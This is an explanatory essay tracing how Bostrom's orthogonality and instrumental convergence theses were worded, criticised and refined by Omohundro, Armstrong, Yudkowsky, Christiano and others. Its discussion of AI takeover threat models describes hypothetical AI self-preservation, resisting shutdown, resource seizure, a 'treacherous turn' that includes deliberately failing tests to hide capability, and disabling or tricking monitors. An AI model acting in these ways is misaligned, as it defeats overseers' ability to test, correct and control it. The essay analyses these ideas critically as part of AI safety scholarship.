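# How the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses spread after Bostrom named them

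## What the two theses say and how Bostrom worded them in 2012 and 2014

The orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis are claims about how an agent's intelligence relates to its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, named both in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a short paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, and restated them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the orthogonality thesis, a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal, including one that people would find pointless or monstrous. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals will tend to share some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. Bostrom was mainly interested in superintelligence, meaning hypothetical machines that reason far better than any human,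 and in the book he used both theses to argue that building one could lead to human extinction.

Both theses rest on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. Suppose a woman is saving money to fly out and see her brother. Seeing him is her final goal and the money is instrumental, so she would stop saving if somebody gave her a ticket. Her neighbour is saving for a piano. They share no final goal, but anyone who knew only that each of them wanted something expensive could have predicted that both would save. Bostrom apparently never defines "final goal" in the book, as the philosopher John Danaher remarked in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the blog *Philosophical Disquisitions*. Danaher takes it to mean a goal to which an agent tailors everything else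 it does.

### Omohundro's "basic AI drives"

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea behind the convergence thesis before it had that name. He did so in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), a paper for the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, which he presented in Memphis that March. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a robot that plays chess. Omohundro argued that unless its designers are very careful, even this robot will resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Being switched off would stop it from playing chess, and more resources help with almost any goal.

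Omohundro's argument starts with a system that can rewrite its own software. Such a system benefits from a good change for the rest of its existence, but a change that accidentally altered its goals would do harm for just as long, judged by its current goals. The system therefore has reason to study itself, make its goals explicit and guard them. Omohundro then used the expected utility theorem from economics to argue that an agent must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are), or else it can lose resources and get nothing back. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend its money travelling in circles. Markets and natural selection weed out only the inconsistencies that some competitor currently exploits. Omohundro thought a self-improving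 machine would look for all of them in advance and remove them wherever doing so took few enough resources.

Omohundro expected almost every sufficiently powerful AI system to converge on one architecture, and he assumed without argument at the decisive step that all AIs want to be rational. Bostrom is more careful. He grants that a clever bookmaker can arrange bets on which an agent with incoherent beliefs is certain to lose. But an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by staying incoherent and may save effort.

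Bostrom also rejected the word "drive", which Omohundro had used for tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In a footnote, he granted that the term is short and evocative but objected that it suggests instrumental goals influence a machine the way urges influence people, through a felt tug that willpower can sometimes resist. He gave the example of filing a tax return. Filing is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies because it averts trouble that would get in the way of most other things a person wants, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. The example also shows how much such a goal depends on circumstances, since people file because they live under a particular tax system and would have no reason to if they moved somewhere without one.

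### The orthogonality thesis in the 2012 paper

Bostrom begins by warning against attributing human motives to machines. Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains are almost identical, and they are close together in the space of all possible minds. Even an alien might well care about food, injury or offspring, because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi, or to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can affect.

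He then asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. According to the thesis, these are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Bostrom then restates it as the claim that "more or less any" level of intelligence could "in principle" go with "more or less any" final goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He does not mean wisdom, or reason in the fuller sense in which a philosopher might call a preference irrational. He illustrates the difference with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man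 could still be a superb planner. Similarly, even if there are objective moral facts that nobody could fully grasp without being moved to act on them, a machine might plan superbly and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom chose the narrow definition because planning skill is what matters for predicting what a machine will do to the world.

In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), written soon after the paper appeared, Danaher called this "a dubious definitional game". Perhaps people who are good at prediction and planning could not stay indifferent to future Tuesdays. Danaher has found a real gap, because Bostrom may define intelligence as he likes, but no definition can settle whether great skill at planning ever comes without the rest of reason.

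An older dispute lies behind this one. David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act and that some desire is always required. If Hume was right, one obvious objection to orthogonality fails, namely that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to hold true moral beliefs and that these would give it moral goals. Bostrom is glad of the support but does not want to depend on it, so he describes three ways in which the thesis could survive if Hume was wrong:

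- Beliefs can sometimes motivate, but an agent might also have standing desires strong enough to override them.
- Some beliefs motivate, but an agent could be arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring those particular beliefs.
- Someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds clearly to a belief or a desire, and yet direct it at any goal.

The three replies are not equally good. The first leaves the critic with the heavy burden of showing that moral beliefs always override other motives, not merely that they carry some weight. Danaher thought a believer in motivating moral beliefs would accept that burden, since such beliefs are supposed to supply decisive reasons. He found the second reply odd in 2012, because skill at planning seems to include skill at forming accurate beliefs. By 2014 he called it the more interesting reply, because an agent may need true beliefs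 about whatever it manipulates but not about morality. The third is hardly an argument. Bostrom adds that it works if somebody could build such a system to pursue any given final goal, which, as Danaher pointed out, restates the orthogonality thesis.

Besides these defences, Bostrom gives little positive argument. In the paper he offers essentially one sentence, arguing that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. That may be enough for a claim about mere possibility, since a single coherent description of a brilliant paperclip-maker goes some way towards establishing it, but not for a claim about which machines people are likely to build.

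He also names three constraints, which he calls weak. A very unintelligent system might not have the memory for very complex motivations. For an agent to have goals at all, they may need to be functionally integrated with its decision-making process, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Danaher asked in 2012 whether some goals might also be out of reach for very intelligent systems, since some are out of reach for very unintelligent ones. The question is fair, but Bostrom's constraints give no reason to expect this, and none of them rules out a superintelligence that wants to calculate pi. The first two mainly limit unintelligent systems with complex goals, and the third allows an intelligent mind to want to be stupid, though perhaps not for long.

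Another footnote limits the thesis more than any of these constraints. Bostrom says that most combinations of intelligence and goal are *logically* possible, but that it does not follow that anyone could easily give a superintelligent agent "some arbitrary or human-respecting final goal". Later authors distinguished weaker and stronger orthogonality theses partly on this basis. Bostrom separately claims that simple goals such as counting sand would be easier to build into a machine than human values, but the thesis does not depend on this claim.

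### Instrumental convergence and the five values

Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do, even if it could want almost anything. We might know what goal its designers intended and trust that they succeeded in giving it that goal. If the machine is a copy of a human brain, it might inherit human motives. Or we could reason from what would be useful to almost any agent, whatever it wanted, which leads to the instrumental convergence thesis.

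Bostrom writes that several instrumental values "are convergent in the sense that their attainment would increase the chances" of an agent's reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", which he takes as "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Critics have since attacked the word "implying", which links what would be useful to what agents will pursue. Bostrom expects the thesis to hold best for the most intelligent agents, since they are the most likely to notice what would help them. He then discusses five convergent values, each with exceptions.

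**Self-preservation.** An agent with a goal for the future can often do more to achieve it if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. This reason is weaker for software, which can copy itself exactly and so may have little use for any one body or running program.

**Goal-content integrity** is Bostrom's name for keeping one's present final goals unchanged. An agent has reason to do this because its future self is more likely to act on those goals if it still has them. Bostrom considers this in a sense more fundamental than survival, because an agent that swaps bodies, memories and skills may have little left to preserve except its goals. The reason applies only to final goals, since any sensible agent revises its subgoals as it learns. Bostrom also lists circumstances in which an agent would benefit from changing its final goals.

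**Cognitive enhancement** can help an agent reach its goals because better reasoning and information lead to better decisions. In the standard formal model, the value of a piece of information is how much it improves the expected result of deciding well. That value is never negative, and it is zero if the information will never change a decision. But the model assumes that other agents cannot see what the agent knows, and that knowledge has no value or disvalue in itself. Outside those assumptions, an agent may do better to stay ignorant. It may also have less need to improve its own thinking if it has good advisers, or if thinking uses too many resources. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He reserves a "very high" instrumental value for an agent with fairly unbounded goals that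 is in a position to become the first superintelligence.

An agent may seek **technological perfection** because better technology turns the same inputs into more of what it wants. But the agent has to spend resources to get the technology and learn to use it, and technology that helps one party can ruin another. The Luddite weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have judged their own interests correctly. The case is strongest for what Bostrom calls a singleton, here a superintelligence with no serious rivals that can settle global policy alone. Even a singleton might hold back if it has no use for a given technology, discounts the future too steeply to invest, or fears that an invention would threaten its stability.

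**Resource acquisition.** With mature technology, an agent could use matter, energy, space and time for almost any purpose. Bostrom argues that even a machine with modest aims would not soon have enough, because he expects additional resources to become much easier to obtain. A single launch of a self-replicating spacecraft could begin the settlement of much of the observable universe. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to plan better and build stronger defences.

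He also considers an agent that discounts the future exponentially. Such an agent need not ever stop expanding, even though the speed of light limits it to polynomial growth and the present value of far-off gains therefore shrinks towards zero. If a probe launched at time *t* uses resources worth *c* and brings in *g*, an agent with discount factor δ compares δᵗ*c* with δᵗ*g*, up to a constant for the delay before the gain arrives. The factor δᵗ cancels, so a later launch date doesn't by itself make the probe less worthwhile.

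An agent may find that more resources aren't worth the effort if it lacks technology that makes expansion easy, or that other agents of equal power have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom's boldest conclusions about resources therefore concern a machine without competitors, and he admits that the strategy of a superintelligence that suspects it has powerful rivals is something "we do not currently fully comprehend".

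Bostrom's best-known illustration of the point about modest aims, given in a footnote, is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent cannot be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Because it maximises expected utility, it has reason to check. Each check makes it a little surer but never certain, and is worth much less than the one before. The agent still keeps checking, and keeps acquiring resources for more checks, as long as no other action has higher expected utility.

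In an illustration with invented numbers, success is worth 1, the agent starts with a doubt of one in a thousand, and each test removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first test is worth 0.0009, the second 0.00009, and the third 0.000009. If testing doesn't reduce the payoff, the agent always has a reason to run another test. If each test reduces the payoff by 0.000001, the agent stops after three, because the fourth would add only 0.0000009. Even a very small reduction can therefore keep the agent's means small, which a small goal alone does not guarantee. Bostrom includes this condition, writing that the agent could seek resources without limit "if there were no relevant cost" to doing so.

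Bostrom cautions that even where the instrumental convergence thesis holds, one can predict that an agent will pursue the convergent values but not how it will do so, because a superintelligence might find means that no human would think of.

### What changed between 2012 and 2014

Chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* has the same title as the paper and repeats most of its text. The changes are small, but several affect how much Bostrom was claiming.

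| Passage | 2012 paper | 2014 book |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligence relates to final goals | "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary" | "orthogonal" |
| Which combinations are possible | more or less any level with more or less any goal | unchanged |
| Limits on the thesis | "modulo some weak constraints" | "Some qualifications could be added to this picture" |
| What makes a value convergent | useful for a wide range of goals and situations | unchanged |
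| Who is likely to pursue such values | "many intelligent agents" | "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" |
| Building a superintelligence that only calculates pi | "probably technically easier" | "in fact technically a lot easier" |
| Whether convergence undermines the assumption that such a machine would be harmless | "suggests" | "entails" |

Lincoln Cannon, who writes on transhumanism, compared the two orthogonality passages in *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) and welcomed the removal of "weak". He still thought the remaining qualifications were fatal. He argued that vast regions of Bostrom's graph are empty or soon will be, because a mind cannot pursue purposes too complex for it to grasp, and purposes that undermine themselves will not last. This objection is correct against the phrase "freely vary", which the book no longer uses. It has less force against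 "more or less any", and Cannon accepts a milder version of the thesis, that goals can vary among intelligent beings far more than our experience of humans and animals suggests.

In the second thesis, the word "situated" makes it clearer that what an agent pursues depends on its situation. "A broad spectrum" describes variety and "many" describes number, but neither means "most". If there are countless possible agents, many agents of very different kinds could seek resources while the majority did not.

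Bostrom summarises his theses more boldly than he states them, so readers can easily come away with stronger claims than the formal ones. In both versions he introduces the convergence thesis by saying that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue some of these goals. The abstract of the 2012 paper drops "likely" and says that agents with a wide range of final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals". The 2014 chapter opens in much the same way. It also says there that, with some caveats, any level of intelligence could go with any final goal, while the formal thesis says "more or less any". An author who cites "Bostrom's thesis" may have any of these versions in mind. Citation dates can also be misleading. In their 2021 paper on power-seeking, Alexander Turner and colleagues appear to quote the 2014 wording of the convergence thesis under the 2012 date.

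Bostrom also moved Hume and Parfit from the main text to the endnotes. The chapter's endnotes include neither the 32 paperclips nor the warning that logical possibility does not mean practical ease, although the main text still describes the points on the graph as "logically possible" agents. The book adds a passage in which a programmer in a hurry chooses a meaningless goal because it is easier to code and easier for an AI to learn. So although the formal statement of orthogonality became slightly more modest, the surrounding claims about what people would build became firmer, and the next chapter's argument depends on those claims.

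### The argument that catastrophe is the "default outcome"

Chapter 8 of the book asks whether the default outcome is doom. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. He says that he can offer "the outlines of an argument" and that there are loose ends. Danaher's third post on the book (2014) arranges the outline into steps, roughly as follows:

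1. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else and shape the future alone.
2. By the orthogonality thesis, we cannot assume that it will have benevolent goals.
3. By the instrumental convergence thesis, it will probably have reason to acquire resources without limit, whatever its goals are.
4. Human beings are made of useful resources and depend on many more.
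5. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and the reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

Bostrom hedges his conclusion with "could" and calls catastrophe "a plausible default outcome". J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes him as writing "the default outcome", without "plausible", while Gregor Betz (2017), in a map of the book's central argument, keeps the weaker wording. The printings may differ. The difference matters because a plausible outcome might still be unlikely.

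The first step comes from the book's sixth chapter rather than from either thesis. Betz therefore lists as a separate premise that the machine can bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. In that chapter, Bostrom measures a machine's "superpowers" against the abilities of others. It must be highly skilled at hacking or strategy compared with other agents, such as its rivals, but in technology research it must substantially outperform the rest of civilisation combined. He thinks one project would probably gain a decisive lead if machines went from roughly human ability to superintelligence at a fast or medium speed. If progress were slow or spread across many rivals, the argument would lose its first step, and much of the case for unlimited resource acquisition would lose its basis, because Bostrom had made it for an agent without competitors.

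The second step also needs more support. Orthogonality implies only that a superintelligence might have calculating pi as its sole goal. To argue that this is a serious danger, Bostrom adds that such goals are much easier to build in than human values, so without special effort the first superintelligence may have one. Gallow raises two doubts about this step, both compatible with orthogonality, before setting them aside for the sake of argument. A very capable system might have no desires at all, much as present software plays chess without wanting to. And if people train a system for a task, it seems likelier to want to do that task than to want something drawn at random from all possible desires.

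The third step requires that taking what humans need be the best way for the machine to achieve its own goal. Bostrom conceded in 2012 that someone might set things up so that a pi-calculating machine got the most digits by promoting human welfare. He placed little trust in such arrangements, because the machine would change its behaviour at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity.

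Danaher suggested in 2012 that the danger rests on convergence alone, since even a machine with a benign final goal may adopt harmful means. That seems hasty, because if great intelligence did bring good final goals with it, harming people would usually defeat the machine's purpose, and it would have strong reasons not to. The orthogonality thesis removes this reassurance by denying that great intelligence ensures good final goals.

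Developers could test a new system by keeping it in a closed environment and releasing it only once it had behaved well for a long time. Bostrom replies that the system could still make what he calls a treacherous turn, because behaving well under observation is itself a convergent instrumental goal. A friendly system will behave well, and so will an unfriendly one that is clever enough to see that good behaviour will get it released. The unfriendly system may also fail some tests on purpose to hide how capable it has become, so that nobody is alarmed. Danaher found this reply plausible but thought it had troubling implications. If it is right, no amount of good behaviour could rule out a later turn, and for all anyone knows a dangerous machine already exists and is waiting to act. He expected Bostrom to say that plenty of reassuring evidence should at least make the danger less probable,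 but did not find him saying so.

Probability theory supports part of the complaint. Good behaviour is evidence of friendliness only to the extent that a friendly system is more likely to show it than an unfriendly one. If an unfriendly machine can recognise the test and imitate a friendly one perfectly, both are equally likely to pass, so passing is no evidence of friendliness. But Bostrom makes the claim only for an unfriendly AI "of sufficient intelligence". An unfriendly system that cannot yet see why it should pretend, or cannot keep pretending, will sometimes behave badly, so a clean record from a system with those limits is some evidence of friendliness.

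## Weaker and stronger forms of the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom gave about one sentence of positive argument for the orthogonality thesis. Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, tried to give a fuller argument in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He quotes Bostrom's wording, says that the thesis "taken literally, is false", and defends a narrower version. Armstrong wrote the paper for the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics* and posted the final text on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the later argument over the thesis's meaning took place.

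Armstrong expected some readers to find the subject too obvious to need a paper, but he wrote one because others had denied the thesis or something close to it. András Kornai, for instance, started from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that to be consistent, every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents. If that argument held for machines, a sufficiently intelligent machine would behave morally whatever its makers intended.

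### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Armstrong's counterexamples to the literal thesis are goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. One is the goal of being less intelligent, which Bostrom had already allowed for. Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how an agent with this goal could have become intelligent. Another is the goal of proving the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being the agent could become. A Gödel statement is, roughly, a true sentence that a given reasoning system cannot prove, so the agent would lose its chance of success by becoming that being. Armstrong excludes all such goals, as well as goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down.

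Subject to those exclusions, Armstrong claims that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". Bostrom had written in 2012 that agents "can freely vary", but Armstrong drops the suggestion of change and claims only that such agents can exist. He makes no claim about what happens to an agent's goals as it becomes more intelligent. Several later critics focus their objections on that process.

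Armstrong begins with agents that nobody could build. His main example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it, and even computable approximations need impractical amounts of processing power. The definition of AIXI doesn't specify where the reward comes from. Armstrong argues that one can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, and AIXI will then pursue that goal.

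This is convincing for the goals it covers, but it does not cover every goal. AIXI maximizes a signal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the reference page *Orthogonality Thesis*, uses a computable relative of AIXI as an example of a design that cannot take every goal. It can pursue goals about what its sensors report, but nobody could easily rework it to aim at making enormous diamonds in the world. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, makes this correction as a firm believer in orthogonality. Armstrong's word "measurable" hides the difficulty, and he says in a footnote that he is setting aside the problems of measurement.

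To get from impossible agents to physically possible ones, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like being with some goal G that designs a machine for our universe. It would design the machine that serves G best, and Armstrong argues that this machine would be a highly intelligent real-world agent with goal G. But the best physical machine with goal G might still be mediocre. If something about G prevented any physical agent from pursuing it well, even a perfect designer couldn't build one that did.

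Armstrong also asks what someone who denies the thesis would have to believe. The denier must hold that there is at least one goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. They must also hold that a human society with a million years and vast resources would fail to design such an algorithm, and that no pattern of training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. Finally, they must hold that a rich society that badly wanted to achieve G, considered as an agent, could not do so. Armstrong thinks this last claim runs against everything we know about human nature. He admits that the other claims all follow from the first and only show how strong it is.

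The example of a society is the most persuasive item on the list, since people have pursued very odd aims with great skill. Armstrong supplies a motive by imagining a powerful being that promises great goods for success and destruction for failure. But a society that pursues G for a reward or out of fear has G only as an instrumental goal. A critic could agree that the frightened society would achieve G and still deny that any intelligent being could want G for its own sake. Armstrong needs the further premise that if an agent can pursue a goal as a means, some agent could pursue it as an end.

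Armstrong next considers machines that people might build, starting with human-level AI. If programmers build an AI around an explicit utility function, they can replace that function with another. Many designs, including neural networks and human brains, have no explicit utility function, so he also gives arguments that don't depend on one. Humans range from saints to serial killers and conceptual artists, and he thinks that if people can build an AI at all, they can probably build one with any goal that some human has had. Rewards could then make that goal more extreme, for example by making a saintly machine even more saintly. People could also build an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate somebody else's plans.

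Armstrong's most ingenious argument starts from the fact that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything, with no loss of intelligence. Suppose an engineer builds a program that combines a human-level AI, which wants above all to survive, with a crude monitor that measures progress towards G and erases the AI if it finds none. The program as a whole pursues G, but the AI still doesn't want G and would presumably disable the monitor if it could. Armstrong expects a humanlike mind to adopt the goal in time, as some hostages come to side with their captors, but this is a guess about a machine based on a few unusual humans. He concedes that his arguments don't prove the thesis for agents we could build, though he thinks they make it more likely.

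Armstrong distinguishes two claims about superhuman machines that would contradict the orthogonality thesis. *Incompleteness* is the claim that there are large categories of goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have. *Convergence* is the stronger claim that all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals, meaning a set smaller than the range of goals humans have now. Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis, but people usually argue about convergence.

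Armstrong gives several good arguments against convergence. A designer with an immoral goal would try to stop its creation from becoming moral, and if convergence is true, every such attempt must fail, even when the designer knows of the danger. He also asks why goals that drift from what the designers intended should all drift to the same place, when accidents and bugs might just as well send them in different directions.

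Another argument involves an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions about the world accurately. Anyone who had an oracle could attach it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask the oracle about the results of each possible action and choose the best. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. So anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must hold that nobody could build an oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. This is a strong argument unless an oracle would have goals that led it to refuse some questions, as a believer in moral convergence would expect. Armstrong's related suggestion, a committee of human-level AIs that checks everything a superintelligence does, works only for moderate superintelligence. He grants that it fails if the machine can trick or seduce any group of overseers.

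Armstrong says these arguments count less against incompleteness than against convergence. They also leave plenty of room for views between convergence and complete independence. For example, someone could accept that every agent on Armstrong's list is possible and still expect nearly all the superintelligences people actually build to have similar goals. Armstrong does not argue against this view. He writes that, for designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

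### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky wrote his page for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and it later moved to the LessWrong wiki. He describes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, if a goal such as making paperclips is tractable, at least one possible agent design would pursue it. This is close to Armstrong's restricted thesis. In the strong form, such an agent "doesn't need to be twisted or complicated or inefficient", and pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

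Yudkowsky explains the idea with a thought experiment about a bribe. Suppose aliens credibly offered humanity a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip. We would have no special intellectual trouble with the problem. We would estimate how many paperclips different policies would produce and look for one that produced a lot, and we would still grow food and do science in the meantime. More generally, let *U* be any rule that scores outcomes. An agent that wants a high *U* for its own sake can be at least as good at getting one as you would be if somebody paid you enough.

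Armstrong needed this premise, which is much stronger than "more or less any goal is possible". Failure at a goal that even a well-paid genius couldn't achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, doesn't count against the thesis.

Yudkowsky means the strong form as an empirical claim that holds in practice, and he specifies what would falsify it. It would be false if a paperclip-maker could stay devoted to paperclips only by having a defect that kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and if that defect also made it less intelligent than a hired paperclip-maker. He also doesn't count the problem of *continuing* to want paperclips as part of the difficulty of making them. It would therefore count against the strong form if an agent found it especially hard to keep its goal, or to build a successor that shares it, whenever the goal was something other than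 kindness to all sentient life.

Yudkowsky says explicitly that the thesis concerns the whole space of possible designs, so one inflexible architecture does not refute it. He also says that it gives no information about what AI researchers will want to build and doesn't imply that paperclips are as valuable as people. He wants it to support two modest conclusions: people could build a nice AI, and if they tried and failed, the AI would not become nice by itself.

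His arguments differ a lot in strength. The weakest is that the space of possible minds is enormous, so there are many chances for some mind to want paperclips. The original version of the page, Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, tests this argument with a parallel case. By the same reasoning, some mind must believe that 2 + 2 = 5, yet most of us would suspect that such a mind was feeble or broken. On the page's account, a sceptic may therefore take this argument to support only an "ultraweak" form of the thesis.

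A better argument is that a paperclip-maker needs only factual knowledge. An agent can answer "Which action would lead to the most paperclips?" by predicting what would happen, without any view about what ought to happen. Clever moral arguments give it no reason to stop, because it never asked whether making paperclips was justified. It can also be good at science without enjoying it for its own sake, as long as it can see that knowing about electromagnetism will eventually help it make paperclips.

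Yudkowsky also appeals to mathematical descriptions of agents that accept any utility function, including agents that can examine themselves and build successors with the same goals. As of early 2017, the most advanced of these needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. With a base of two, a proposition of size ten would need about 2^1024 steps, a number with 309 digits. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who thinks all AIs will end up valuing sentient life has to explain why researchers could find an efficient version of this procedure for kindness but not for paperclips. That is a fair challenge, but nobody had an efficient version for either. The mathematics makes the weak form very plausible, but the strong form still depends mostly on the bribe argument.

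### How much efficiency could a goal cost?

In a long exchange in the comments on the original Arbital page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pressed Yudkowsky on this gap. Readers could vote on the thesis, and Yudkowsky had put his confidence at 99%. Christiano asked whether an "arbitrarily intelligent" agent could be a stupid search running on an unlimited computer, or whether it had to use its resources well. He wrote that 99% "seems clearly crazy" on the second reading.

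Yudkowsky proposed counting orthogonality as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. Christiano had a stricter version in mind, in which efficiency approached 100% as the agents became more sophisticated. But he thought 99% confidence was far too high even for a version that required only half the efficiency, which he would have called "very likely".

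He suggested several ways in which a goal might cost something:

- A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which are good mainly at spreading themselves. Keeping them in check takes effort, and an agent with undemanding values could save some of that effort by letting its character drift.
- The best learning methods may work by optimising sensory signals, so that aiming them at anything beyond the senses uses up a constant share of the agent's resources.
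- An agent may have to build its goal into its behaviour at many levels, in which case a complicated goal would always cost a little more than a simple one.

Christiano presented these as possibilities and thought it more important that nobody really understood the matter. He also thought that if orthogonality failed, the failure was much more likely to put machines with human values at a disadvantage than machines that wanted paperclips, so most plausible failures would be bad news.

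Christiano estimated how much a loss of efficiency would matter by imagining a race between two projects in which the more productive one takes over the world. If productivity varies so much that one standard deviation is a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time, and one with a 50% handicap about 24% of the time. He called a small loss of efficiency regrettable but far from catastrophic, though he noted that it would matter more in a longer contest, where luck averages out.

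The exchange is more useful than most of the literature on this subject because it shifts the question from whether an intelligent agent can have certain goals to how much harder those goals are for it to have. Objecting that some goals are slightly harder to have is very different from objecting that they are impossible.

### The 2025 book and its notes

Yudkowsky has since restated the thesis for a much larger audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The fifth chapter makes the point through a fable about birds on another planet who feel that a nest is "correct" only if it holds a prime number of stones. The book's online notes continue the fable and use Bostrom's term for its moral in *Orthogonality: AIs Can Have (Almost) Any Goal*. Another section of the notes, *Instrumental Convergence*,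 also takes its title from Bostrom and applies the familiar argument for self-preservation to a superintelligence.

The notes give something like the strong form in softer words: in principle, it is almost never much harder to pursue a goal for its own sake than as a means to something else. Their version of the bribe example is a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. That person wouldn't stop after noticing that cubes are boring, and neither would a machine whose calculations about cubes directly guide its actions. Such a machine could get top marks in an ethics exam and still make cubes.

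Yudkowsky and Soares add that none of this affects how easy or hard it is to create an AI with a particular goal. Their fourth chapter argues separately that the only preferences that current training methods instil unusually easily are complex, weird and unintended ones. Bostrom had argued nearly the reverse, that the danger came from how much easier it was to give a machine a *simple* goal, such as calculating pi. Both accounts combine orthogonality with a second premise about what developers will produce, and both end with a machine that doesn't care about people. The second premises are hard to reconcile, and orthogonality doesn't help to choose between them.

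### From possible to likely

A common complaint about the thesis is that people defend it in a weak form and use it in a strong one. An early reader comment on Arbital called the form they defend true but useless, and the form they use useful but implausible. The reader added that arguing from the size of mind space is like arguing that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. Yudkowsky replied that the argument from size was never supposed to settle the question and that his later arguments were more specific. His reply answers the point about integers but not the charge of switching between forms, which concerns how people use the thesis.

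Later critics have pressed the charge in more detail. People may be switching between three claims. The weakest is that an intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and so need not be friendly. A stronger claim is that the machines people build have a substantial chance of being unfriendly. The strongest is that goals and intelligence are close to statistically independent, so knowing how intelligent a machine is would tell us almost nothing about its goals. If we also assume that a machine's goal is like a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for human beings, disaster looks almost certain.

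Suppose developers build a thousand very intelligent machines. Armstrong's thesis and both of Yudkowsky's forms could be true whether 990 of the machines or only ten want roughly what their developers intended, with the rest wanting things that nobody would have chosen. Evidence about which outcome to expect has to come from elsewhere, such as the methods developers use and how well they check the results.

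The thesis's name can confuse readers, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" for uncorrelated variables. Some of the wording can too. Discussing machines that people could build, Armstrong defends the claim that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. A reader could take this to mean that an intelligent agent is about as likely to have one goal as another, but his arguments support only the weaker claim that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible.

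The thesis's main proponents mostly don't infer the stronger form from the weaker one, at least in their formal arguments. Bostrom adds a separate (and doubtful) premise about which goals are easy to build, and Yudkowsky and Soares say outright that they need one. Defenders have replied to critics that the thesis was meant to be obvious, and was meant to correct people who assume a brilliant machine would find paperclips beneath it. That defence is reasonable, but it also means that the thesis shouldn't count as much evidence of danger. Writers who list it first among the reasons to expect catastrophe invite readers to misunderstand it.

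In a 2025 blog post about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and with the same title, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls orthogonality one of the "crucial underpinnings" of the book's case and announces a public debate with Soares on the subject. Aaronson rejects a "practical version" of the thesis. He thinks anyone who accepts that version can no longer regard education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better. He allows that a machine might master all of human moral philosophy and never question its order to make paperclips, but he denies that this is a trivial truth.

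To support his view, Aaronson argues that most of the professors who became Nazis were second-rate, and that first-rate physicists such as Max Planck despised the movement, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as rare exceptions. Armstrong had used similar material for the opposite purpose, opening his paper with a list of great scientists that runs from the humane Charles Darwin to the vindictive Isaac Newton, the Nazi physicist Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. Neither list is a fair sample, and even a proper survey would cover only humans, who share a brain design and mostly grow up among people trying to teach them decency. Aaronson may well be right that knowledge tends to improve people. That would be evidence against statistical independence in humans, but not against the modest thesis.

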